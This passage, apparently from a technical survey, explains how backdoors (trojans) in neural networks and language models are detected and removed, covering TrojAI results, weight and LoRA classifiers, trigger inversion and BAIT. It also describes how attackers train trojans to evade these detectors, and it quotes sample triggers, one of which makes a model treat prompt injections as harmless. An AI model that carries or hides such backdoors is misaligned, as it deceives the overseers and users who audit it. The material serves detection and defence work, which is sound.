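The ordinary prompts must also exclude the trigger. If the trigger is common in them, the reference learns the suspect's response to it, and the difference between the two models disappears. Common trigger words caused a similar problem for Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor.

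Finally, the evaluation prompts must come close to the trigger. The researchers generated most of the 518 groups without reference to any trojan but added a few near the triggers by hand. An attacker can avoid this part of the method by using an arbitrary string as the trigger, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning.

The suspect model can generate some candidates itself, an idea borrowed from scanners that look for memorised training data. Of 512 texts that the Harry Potter model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger. Scoring by plain distance instead of cosine ranked it second, between two strings of numbers and arithmetic.

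### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to escape detection. They penalized differences from the anchor's activations, either on near misses alone or on both near misses and ordinary prompts. The table shows the attack success rate and the rank of the Harry Potter group.

| Penalty strength | Near misses: success | Near misses: rank | Both kinds: success | Both kinds: rank |
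|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

Every penalty weakened the trojan, which supports the researchers' claim that hiding it makes it less effective. But an attacker may accept a weaker trojan. With the weakest penalty on both kinds of prompt, the trojan still worked about half the time, and an examiner who read only the top ten groups would have missed the Harry Potter group.

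The experiment covers one trojan and one form of evasion, and the researchers call it preliminary. It doesn't show that other trojans would be as hard to hide.

### Removing a trojan without a clean reference

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, replace the clean reference with copies of the suspect. They make six pairs of copies. In each pair, they fine-tune one copy on clean data and the other on the same data plus a new trojan of their own. Subtracting the weights gives

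Δ_i = θ_trojaned,i − θ_clean,i.

Both copies start from the suspect model, so any trojan already in it largely cancels out in the difference between them. The remaining difference shows where this network stores a newly planted trojan. The method assumes that the attacker's trojan uses the same parts of the network.

For each channel j, roughly one hidden unit's weights, they compute

s_j = average size of Δ_i,j + λ × average agreement between pairs,

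where agreement is the cosine similarity between two pairs' changes, with negative values set to zero. They reset the highest-scoring 3 percent of MLP channels in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, or 8 percent in a 13-billion-parameter one, and then fine-tune on about 200 clean examples.

The table gives average attack success rates over five kinds of attack, recomputed from the paper's individual results.

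| Target behaviour and model size | Before | After clean fine-tuning only | After Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted sentiment, 7 billion | 28% | 29% | 2% |
| Slanted sentiment, 13 billion | 52% | 52% | 3% |
| Refusal, 7 billion | 82% | 83% | 7% |
| Refusal, 13 billion | 88% | 88% | 26% |

The sentiment results are less informative than they look, because two of the five attacks worked less than 7 percent of the time to begin with.

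The agreement term seems to contribute little to removing the trojan. In one refusal test, ranking channels by size alone reduced attack success to 10.3 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for the combined score and 77 percent for agreement alone. However, the combined score preserved slightly more of the model's general ability.

An examiner can't use this procedure to determine whether the suspect model had a trojan, since the subtraction is designed to give the same result either way. It is an option for someone who wants to use a model they don't fully trust and can accept some remaining risk.

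That risk probably depends on how closely the planted trojans resemble the attacker's. Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one known trigger could also disable others. In their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a trojan that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. But two trojans that made the model print a fixed sentence still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed trojans of other kinds.

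## Learning from many clean and trojaned models

Li and Kim plant trojans of their own to learn where a suspect network would store one. An examiner can extend this idea by collecting many models labelled clean or trojaned and training a classifier to tell them apart. The boundary between the two groups then serves as the standard of normal, and the examiner flags a suspect network that falls on the trojaned side.

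The examiner first has to turn each model into a list of numbers, called features, taken from its outputs or its weights. The rest is ordinary machine learning, except that each training example is a whole network, which takes a lot of compute to produce. Reese and colleagues put the training time for one of TrojAI's simpler models, such as an image classifier, at 5 to 10 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, so training fifty would take 250 to 500 hours.

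### Learning which inputs to try

The early forms of this approach used outputs. Kolouri and colleagues published Universal Litmus Patterns in 2020, and Xu and colleagues published Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) in 2021. Both methods learn a small set of test inputs together with the classifier:

1. Run every training model on the test inputs and join its outputs into one list.
2. Train a small classifier to predict from that list whether the model has a trojan.
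3. Adjust the inputs as well as the classifier to reduce the errors, and repeat.

The finished inputs don't have to contain a trigger or look like ordinary data, as long as clean and trojaned models respond to them differently. The examiner needs only a suspect model's outputs on these inputs to judge whether it is trojaned.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which MNTD did poorly. The organisers trained 3,000 small image classifiers, half of them with trojans, and gave the teams a third of the models, with labels. They made the trojans harder to find by starting the trojaned networks from clean ones and penalising differences from them. On the test models, MNTD's AUROC was 0.63 and the winning team's was 0.9998. For most of the networks, the winning team computed simple summary statistics of each layer's weights and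 trained simple models on those statistics.

Another track asked teams to build trojans that would escape detection. MNTD did no better than chance against the winning entries, even when the organisers trained it on the submitted networks with labels. The organisers then used one of the leading methods to make 500 trojaned networks for a final round. MNTD scored 0.498, but two teams scored 1.00, one of which applied a classifier directly to the weights.

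So labelled examples are not enough if the features don't capture the difference between clean and trojaned models. The weights contained clear evidence of the trojans, but MNTD's queries didn't reveal it.

### Linear weight classification

The weights of a trojaned model don't differ from a clean model's in any obvious way. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether they are larger, since a trojaned model has to react strongly to a small trigger. In image classifiers from TrojAI, the average size of the weights separated clean from trojaned models no better than chance. But a classifier given the size of every weight tensor (a matrix, or its equivalent with more dimensions) as a separate feature was right 64 percent of the time, so the information that distinguishes the models was spread over many tensors.

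They therefore asked whether a linear classifier could separate the two groups if it used individual weights as features. In outline, their method works as follows:

1. If all the models come from the same base, subtract the base's weights from each model.
2. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
3. If the models started from random weights instead, sort the entries of each tensor.
4. Select the 25 most informative tensors, and from these the 1,000 most informative weights.
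5. Fit a linear classifier to the 1,000 selected values.

The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each value t_k by a learned coefficient c_k and converts the sum into a probability:

P(trojan) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀t₁₀₀₀ + b)).

### Selecting the weights

A network may have hundreds of millions of weights, far too many for a classifier that learns from a few hundred models. Huster and colleagues score each weight k by how well it separates the groups on its own:

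score_k = |AUROC_k − 0.5|.

A weight with an AUROC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because the classifier can give it a negative coefficient. The selection starts with tensors because they differ so much in size. A normalisation layer may have 64 weights and a word-embedding table 20 million, so the table could fill the list of 1,000 weights even if the smaller layer were more informative.

Selecting from so many candidates requires a fair number of models. Suppose the examiner has ten clean and ten trojaned models, each with 100 million weights, and none of the weights is related to the trojan. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten models out of 20, so a given weight separates the groups perfectly by chance with probability 2/184,756. About 1,080 weights would do so, enough to fill the whole list with noise. With 25 models in each group, the expected number falls below 0.000002.

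Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training models. A TrojAI language round from January 2022 provided only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the resulting classifiers did poorly. The organisers later released more models from that round. Retrained on the larger set, every classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77.

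### Subtracting the base and normalising

Subtraction matters because of the division that follows it. In principle, subtraction alone does not help a linear classifier. It shifts every model by the same amount, so a boundary that separated the groups before will still separate them if it is shifted by that amount too.

Suppose fine-tuning changes a typical weight in a tensor by 0.0005, and a trojan doubles the change in one weight to 0.001. A clean model fine-tuned for longer may change by 0.001 in a typical weight, including that one. The weight then has the same value in both models, but dividing its change by the typical change gives 2 for the trojaned model and 1 for the clean one. Dividing without first subtracting the base model's weights would not help, because the standard deviation would mostly reflect those weights. Khilar's rescaling of weight differences corrected for the same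 kind of mismatch.

On three TrojAI rounds with fine-tuned models, subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96, from 0.97 to 0.99 and from 0.90 to 0.97. It made no difference on two rounds whose models started from random weights and so had no common base.

### Sorting

Sorting is meant for models that started from different random weights, whose hidden units are in unrelated orders. After sorting, the tensors (5, 1, 3) and (3, 5, 1) both become (1, 3, 5), so the first feature is always the smallest weight in the tensor, whichever unit it belongs to.

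The cost is that the classifier no longer knows where each value came from, which matters for fine-tuned models because they share their base's order. Huster and colleagues compared the two versions on the networks from the 2022 challenge, which started from random weights, and on fine-tuned models from a TrojAI round:

| Models | Start | AUROC unsorted | AUROC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
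| Ten kinds of object, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| A hundred kinds of object, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI images, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI images, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI images, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The loss on fine-tuned models may be smaller than the last two rows suggest, because both versions scored 0.99 on the hidden test models from the same TrojAI round.

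Reese and colleagues at SRI International tried to keep more of the information by using classifiers whose output doesn't depend on the order of the units. On small networks that detect malicious PDF files, one such classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 from the raw weights, compared with 0.67 from histograms of the weights. But even ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights required more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics card has.

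### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI was the largest test of such classifiers. The US agency IARPA started the programme in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the evaluations. Research teams competed in rounds, each with its own task and its own models. The organisers divided the models for a round into three sets:

- They published the training models with labels.
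- They kept the test models on their own server. Teams submitted a program, which ran there without an internet connection, and received its scores. They could submit again about every 12 hours.
- They kept the holdout models back to check whether teams had gradually tuned their programs to the test models.

Nobody could inspect a test model by hand, so a detector had to work without help. Over the life of the programme the organisers made 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans:

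| Domain | Models | Training models per round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6,790 | 287 to 1,104 |
| Text tasks such as sentiment and question answering | 6,882 | 48 to 1,656 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | 48 to 384 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | 48 to 238 |
| Object detection | 918 | 121 to 144 |
| Large language models | 194 | 2 to 12 |

The organisers reduced the training sets to encourage detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from a few examples. They also trained models from random weights where feasible, because detection was much easier when the models shared a base.

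### Results by round

The January 2026 final report includes results for linear weight classification and for a simpler method from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley. The ICSI team trained standard classifiers on statistics of each model's weights, such as means, norms and singular values. The table shows AUROCs on the hidden test models. The "best other entry" is the best competing detector at the time of Huster and colleagues' paper.

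| Round | Task | Linear weight classification | ICSI weight statistics | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | not reported | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | not reported | 0.96 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
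| August 2023 | Reinforcement learning, varied settings | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

These results are now dated and provide little evidence about current chat models, because the models tested were small networks built for one task each. The results do show that one method, with almost no tuning, could match detectors that other teams had designed for a particular round.

Simple statistics were often enough to detect trojans. The ICSI method scored 0.99 on the PDF networks, well above SRI's more elaborate classifiers, and took about ten minutes to classify all the models in the round. It was less reliable on other cybersecurity rounds, scoring 0.99 on one round of malware detectors and 0.72 on another.

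The exception most relevant to an examiner is the February 2023 round, whose test models had different triggers from its training models and came from a different distribution. Linear weight classification scored 0.52, with a cross-entropy of 1.14. Giving every model a probability of 0.5 would have produced a cross-entropy of 0.69, so the classifier often assigned a high probability to the wrong label. Only one entry exceeded an AUROC of 0.8, and it used a form of trigger inversion.

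### Larger models, overfitting and transfer

TrojAI's teams found that weight analysis worked best on small models for which they had a reference set, and became less effective as models got larger. The ICSI team held the dataset and trigger type fixed and saw detection worsen as model size increased. Similarly, Huster and colleagues' classifiers for question-answering models did better on two simpler language models than on the more complex RoBERTa.

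One explanation is that a large network has spare capacity, so many tiny changes can add up to a trojan without any of them standing out. Another is that a larger network produces more candidate features, so the examiner needs more labelled models to avoid selecting noise. The ICSI team warns that different architectures aren't strictly comparable, so its results don't settle which explanation is right. In the rounds with large language models, both problems occurred together, because teams had at most 12 training models. Trigger inversion held up better as models grew.

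The organisers also looked for overfitting, where a detector memorises its training models instead of learning general signs of a trojan. In an image round from February 2021, one leading team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but badly on the hidden ones. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. For the teams examined, test scores weren't much better than holdout scores, so repeated submissions had not leaked much about the test models.

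Good performance on one round often failed to carry over to the next, even though the tasks were closely related. The organisers tested this by running the detectors from three successive image rounds on the models from all three. One team's detector did well on the December 2020 round it was made for and poorly on the rounds before and after. Another team's submissions carried over better with each round, so the problem was not inevitable. The test included every kind of detector that teams had entered.

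Transfer between domains was worse. Reese and colleagues report that techniques for images often failed on language models and that teams had to work substantially to adapt them. A classifier trained on individual weights can't take a model with a different architecture as input, because the list of weights has a different length.

### Classifying LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters suit this approach unusually well. They are cheap to train in large numbers, and each one already is a weight difference. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe each adapter with 20 numbers, five for each of the query, key, value and output matrices in one attention layer. With singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_r for a matrix, the five are:

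- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size, √(σ₁² + … + σ_r²)
- the leading share, E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ_r)
- the entropy, H = −(π₁ log π₁ + … + π_r log π_r), where π_j is σ_j divided by the sum of all the singular values
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

The idea is that a trojan teaches the adapter one simple rule, so more of the change should lie in a single direction. For example, if a rank-4 adapter has singular values of 4, 4, 4 and 4, the leading share is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39, the highest possible for that rank. If another rank-4 adapter has singular values of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the sum is the same, but the share rises to 0.63 and the entropy falls to 1.07.

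A logistic regression uses the 20 numbers to classify an adapter as clean or trojaned. The 400 clean training adapters came from eight datasets, including general instructions, mathematics and code. The 100 trojaned ones responded to either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and poisoned examples made up 1, 3 or 5 percent of their training data. The classifier made no errors on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new trojaned ones for each of the three base models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B.

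No single statistic would have achieved this. The table gives the AUROC of each one alone on the training adapters, averaged over the four matrices:

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Overall size | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Leading share | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The most useful statistic differs from one base model to the next, which is why the researchers trained a separate classifier for each.

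A perfect score on this test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test adapters closely resembled the training adapters. The poisoned ones had the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. Every adapter in the main test changed only the 21st layer, and the researchers had found that clean and poisoned adapters were much harder to separate in early layers. An adapter from a public hub may change every layer, use another rank and come from a different training recipe.

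### The fall at seven billion parameters

The fall in AUROC from 1.00 to 0.65 that Khilar cites comes from Lelle (2026), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. The detector applies a threshold to a single statistic, so it is much simpler than a classifier with 20 features. Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a chatbot. The trojaned adapters classified an injection as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

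An adapter in this study changes 196 matrices. For each one, Lelle computes

size = ‖ΔW‖ / √(d_in × d_out),

where ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, so it is high when the change is uneven across the network. On Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, all 30 trojaned adapters scored above all four clean ones. On the 7-billion-parameter version, a trojaned adapter scored higher in only 49 of the 76 possible pairs, which gives the AUROC of 0.645. Lelle tried 19 such statistics at that size, and none exceeded 0.70.

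Weak trojans don't explain the failure on the 7-billion-parameter adapters. The adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had an attack success rate of 96 percent, but their average score was the same as the clean average. Six of the 19 adapters did have weak trojans. They had trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and their average attack success rates were 6 and 26 percent, respectively.

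The main cause was the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data. A trojan raised the score by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one. In the larger model, the trojan had less effect and scores varied more between seeds.

Thresholds didn't carry over between ranks either. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters caught no trojans at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. This is easy to fix, because the adapter's configuration file includes its rank and the examiner can calibrate a threshold for each rank.

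On Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, the same statistic was close to chance, while the average size of the changes separated the groups perfectly. But each group had only three adapters, so a statistic unrelated to trojans would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Lelle reports ten statistics for this model.

The two adapter studies are compatible. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found that overall size is a poor guide. Their largest base model had about three billion parameters, and nobody has yet reported how their 20 features perform on one with seven billion.

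### A reference for known attacks

A classifier trained on clean and trojaned models learns whatever separates those two groups. It can misclassify a trojaned model as clean if that model differs from clean models in some other way, even if the model is highly abnormal.

Suppose each model has two features, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among clean models. Every trojan in the training set raises the first feature to about 6 and does not change the second. The classifier will rely on the first feature and give the second a coefficient near zero. If a new kind of trojan raises only the second feature to 10, the classifier will label the model clean, even though that value is ten standard deviations from the clean mean. A test against a null distribution built from the same clean models would detect this trojan.

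The examiner can therefore use the clean half of the collection both to train the classifier and to test each suspect model for unusual features of any kind. This test will also flag harmless models that were trained in unusual ways, so it needs its own threshold.

An examiner can get some idea of whether a new attack resembles the old ones by leaving one kind of trojan out of training and testing on it. Huster and colleagues did this with 400 classifiers of clothing images and two triggers, a checkerboard and a faint watermark. After training on one trigger, the sorted version of their method detected the other with AUROCs of 0.83 to 1.00, while the unsorted version scored between 0.45 and 0.63. The result is encouraging, but both groups had the same architecture, task and training procedure, and the February 2023 round shows how badly the method can do when more than the trigger changes.

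The same precaution applies to the clean models. If all the trojaned adapters in a collection come from one dataset and the clean ones from eight others, a classifier can score perfectly by recognising the dataset. Pairing each trojaned model with a clean one trained on the same data with the same settings removes that shortcut.

None of this covers an attacker who trains a trojan to evade the classifier, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume there isn't one. They suggest that such an attacker could spread the change over more singular directions or more of the attention matrices. They expect this to weaken the trojan, but they didn't test it.

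## Searching for the trigger with clean data

A classifier that distinguishes clean models from trojaned ones needs dozens of labelled models to train on. A firm that paid someone else to train a network may have only the finished model and the test data it kept to check it. The firm can use these to search for the trigger directly.

In trigger inversion, an optimiser looks for a change to the input that makes the suspect model misbehave as a trigger would. The search starts from clean inputs and tries each candidate trigger on them. The model's behaviour on the unaltered inputs is the normal behaviour that a real trigger must override. A small change that sends every photograph to the same wrong class is much more suspicious than one that makes the model misread a single photograph of a stop sign, which is only an adversarial example.

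### The smallest patch that works

Many image methods build on Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. These methods assume that the trojan makes the model assign any image containing the trigger to one class, the target class. Getting the model to assign images from every other class to a given class normally takes a large change to the images. If the given class is the target class, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest sufficient change is no larger than the trigger.

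The method has four steps:

1. Pick a class t and suppose that it is the target.
2. Find the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images of the other classes to t.
3. Repeat this for every class.
4. Check whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the patch's colours, and a mask m, which sets how much of each original pixel the pattern replaces. For each pixel, the altered image is

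x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

If the original pixel has brightness 200, the pattern is black (0) and the mask is 0.25, the new brightness is 150. Because the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, the optimiser can adjust it gradually by gradient descent. It minimises

average over clean images x of loss(f(x′), t) + λ|m|,

where f is the suspect model and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to t, and the second penalises large patches. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99 percent of the clean images.

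### Comparing the classes

The search always returns a patch, even for a clean class, so the examiner has to decide whether any patch is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the patch sizes from their median.

Suppose a model has ten classes, with mask sizes of 95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 97, 101, 99, 103 and 20. The median is 99.5 and the MAD is 2.5. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed values, and gives 3.71. The score for each class is

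|mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The last class scores 79.5/3.71 ≈ 21, far above the threshold of 2. The test flags only unusually small masks, and the next smallest, with a size of 95, scores 1.2, below the threshold.

An ordinary standard deviation would work less well, because the outlier inflates it. In this example the mean is 92 and the standard deviation is 25, so the last class is only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean. In a sample of ten, no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

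Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. Each trojaned model had a class that scored above 3, and no class in the clean versions reached 2. Two of the trojaned models shared a clean version, so the test included only five clean models, too few to estimate the false positive rate.

The threshold also applies to each class separately. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3 percent of clean classes would fall more than two standard deviations below the average, or about 29 classes in a model with 1,283. In the trojaned face model of that size, the method flagged 23 clean classes along with the real target.

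The recovered patch may differ from the attacker's trigger. For the digit model, the original trigger covered 16 pixels and the recovered one had a mask size of 12, in the same corner. For a face model that other researchers had trojaned, the original covered 3,481 pixels and the recovered one had a mask size of 311, in a different part of the image. The recovered patch still activated the trojan, so the model had learned to respond to a wider range of patterns than the attacker's trigger. An examiner can use such a patch as evidence of a trojan, but it may not show what the trigger looks like.

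### When the other classes are a poor reference

Neural Cleanse needs no clean model because it compares the mask for each class with the masks for the suspect model's other classes. If every class is a trojan target, all ten masks might have sizes near 20, and none would stand out.

The test can fail well before that point. With five masks of 18 to 22 and five of 98 to 102, the median is 60 and the MAD is 40, so even the smallest mask scores only 0.7. Wang, Yao and colleagues assume that most classes are clean because planting many trojans increases the risk of discovery, but an attacker who knows about this test has a reason to take that risk.

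The test is also useless for a model with two classes, such as one that labels reviews positive or negative. The median is then halfway between the two mask sizes, so both classes always score 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67.

A detector can also mistake a clean class for a trojan's target if the class is easy to recognise. To avoid this, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, search for a trigger that doesn't resemble the class's own features. This helps separate the two because a trojan's target class has evidence from both its ordinary features and the trigger, while a clean class has only its ordinary features.

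Suppose a simplified classifier scores an input by taking its dot product with a vector for each class. Class A's vector is (5, 0, 0) and class B's is (0, 3, 2), where the 5 and the 3 come from ordinary features and the 2 comes from a trojan. For inputs of length one, the highest possible score is 5 for A and √13 ≈ 3.6 for B, so A looks more suspicious. If the search excludes both classes' ordinary features, the highest score falls to 0 for A and 2 for B, so B looks more suspicious.

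Real networks don't separate features this neatly, so Yang and colleagues use a penalty instead of a strict constraint. They estimate each class's ordinary features from a few clean images, then penalise candidate triggers whose activations point in the same direction as those features. The penalty can be added to Neural Cleanse or other inversion methods, and it improved several of them in tests on three standard image datasets.

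The clean images don't always have to come from the model's own task. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses unlabelled, unrelated pictures to examine versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. For each class, it searches for one faint pattern that makes all the pictures match that class better than any other. The pattern can't change any pixel by more than 4/255 of the full range.

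### Triggers that are not patches

A trigger such as a sepia tint or a slight warping changes nearly every pixel, and does so differently in each image, so no small mask can describe it. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei et al., 2022) therefore introduces FeatureRE, a method that looks for regularities in the network's activations, or features, instead of its input.

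If a trigger works on any image, the network's response to it should depend little on the rest of the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues found that certain activations took nearly the same values on all triggered images. The activations for triggered images therefore lay close to a hyperplane.

FeatureRE splits the model into a first part A, which turns an image into features, and a second part B, which turns features into a class. It then trains a small image-editing network F to act as the trigger, together with a mask m that selects features. The search tries to meet four conditions:

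- Replacing the selected features of a clean image with their average value on edited images makes B choose the target class.
- The edited image F(x) stays close to the original x.
- The selected features of A(F(x)) vary little from one edited image to the next.
- The mask selects few features.

The first condition is the objective, and the other three keep the search from finding a meaningless solution. FeatureRE reports a trojan if the recovered trigger succeeds more than 80 percent of the time. This fixed threshold doesn't depend on the other classes, so it could in principle catch a model in which every class is a target. But the examiner needs separate evidence that clean models stay below 80 percent.

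Across seven kinds of attack, FeatureRE classified 93 percent of models correctly on average. On digit classifiers whose trojans were triggered by warping the input, it detected 9 of 10 trojaned models, while four earlier inversion methods detected 3 to 7. It also flagged 1 of 10 clean models.

Newer work describes the same difficulty. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that when an attacker hides the trigger among an image's ordinary features, imprecise inversion tends to recover those features instead. Larger models and higher resolutions made detection harder, and triggers covering the full image were even harder to detect. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), Neural Cleanse-style inversion also has trouble with composite triggers, which combine several parts.

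One kind of composite trojan, in a model that answers questions about pictures, needs both a visual and a verbal trigger. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's researchers raised the detection AUROC from 0.6 to 0.92 by searching for both triggers together.

### Why text is harder

An optimiser can darken a pixel gradually, but it can't turn "cat" into "dog" gradually, because the steps in between aren't tokens. The alternative is to try token sequences one by one, but a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion sequences of three tokens.

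The optimiser can avoid this problem by using blends of tokens. DBS, a method from TrojAI, gives every token a weight, then shifts the weight towards a single token by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax turns them into weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, the first token's weight rises to 0.99. DBS lowers the temperature in stages because starting with a low one would leave the optimiser stuck on a poor token.

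Even a perfect search can return words that aren't the trigger. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding "masterpiece" to a negative review pushes the answer towards "positive" even if the model has no trojan. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer "positive" whenever the prompt contained "Tell me seriously." When they ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive", "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th.

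Their remedy adapts the penalty of Yang and colleagues to text. The score for a candidate trigger z and target class t is

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z),

and lower scores are more suspicious. M is the average probability of the correct class minus that of t, measured on clean examples of other classes with z added. C measures whether z moves the model's activations towards those of genuine examples of t. It is the average cosine similarity between the shift that z causes and the direction from the original example to an example of t.

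| Token | M | C | J with λ = 50 | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective" | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| "seriously" | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

"Seriously" changes the answer but makes a negative review resemble a positive one much less than "effective" does. The method then builds longer triggers one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each length.

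The examiner has to choose λ and the layer in which to measure the activations. Li and colleagues do this without an outside clean model. They fine-tune some copies of the suspect model on clean data and others with a known trojan, then choose the settings that best separate the two groups. Li and Kim's removal method relies on similar copies.

In tests on four-billion-parameter models that sort questions into seven topics, the method detected 38 of 40 trojaned models and identified the target class. It wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean models. Without the penalty, it detected none of the trojaned models and flagged all 10 clean ones. DBS detected 15 trojaned models and flagged 9 clean ones.

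The full search took 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours, on an A100 chip for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A version that searches over embeddings instead of tokens took 20 minutes and caught 35 of the 40, with 2 false alarms, but it doesn't recover the trigger's words.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. With "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", neither version detected any of ten trojaned models. But the trojan was less selective, since twenty other words of praise also set it off, with a median success rate of 42 percent. A run-time filter for out-of-place words also removed the trigger.

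This approach has progressed quickly. A year earlier, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler penalty on only ten small models. That version still needed a reference, because it used the model from before fine-tuning to exclude words with an obvious positive or negative meaning. Both versions apply only to models that choose from a fixed set of answers.

### Searching for the target output

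A chatbot can produce almost any text, so the examiner can't try every possible answer as the target. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ possible seven-token answers. Searching for the trigger and the target together doesn't work well either. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried this in *BAIT* (2025), using four optimisers on a trojaned Llama 2 model. The loss settled at about 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave 0.1.

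BAIT searches only for the target, the malicious sentence that the trigger produces. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, so a model trained repeatedly on the same malicious sentence learns how the sentence continues as well as what triggers it. If the examiner supplies the first word, the model may complete the sentence without the trigger.

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 poisoned answers that begin "We have kidnapped you", and 500 clean answers that begin with "We" and continue in other ways. After "We", the next word is "have" in two-thirds of the examples. After "We have kidnapped", nearly every example continues with the attacker's sentence, because clean answers almost never start like that.

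Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of each target token once the model has the earlier ones. It depends on α, the probability that the model gives the full target on poisoned training examples, and on the target's length m. When the vocabulary is large and the poisoned share isn't tiny, their bound for token t is close to

α^((t+1)/m).

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth. The derivation assumes that clean answers contain the target's tokens only about as often as any other token. Common words break this assumption, so the bound can guide the search but is not guaranteed to hold.

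The search needs about 20 ordinary prompts and works as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the answer to every prompt.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, add it to the answer. If the probabilities are widely spread, abandon this starting token. In between, try each of the five leading tokens and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
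4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, and score the sequence by the average probability of its tokens.
5. Repeat for every starting token, and flag the model if the best sequence scores above 0.9.

Normal answers depend on the question, so their probabilities, averaged across questions, should spread out after a few words. A planted sentence continues the same way whatever the question, so its averaged probabilities should stay concentrated.

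The third step matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one model whose target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the average probabilities after "We" were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the token with the highest average produced a sentence about hiring a web developer, which scored 0.37. BAIT instead looked one token ahead. The most probable token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the target.

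### Results on 153 language models

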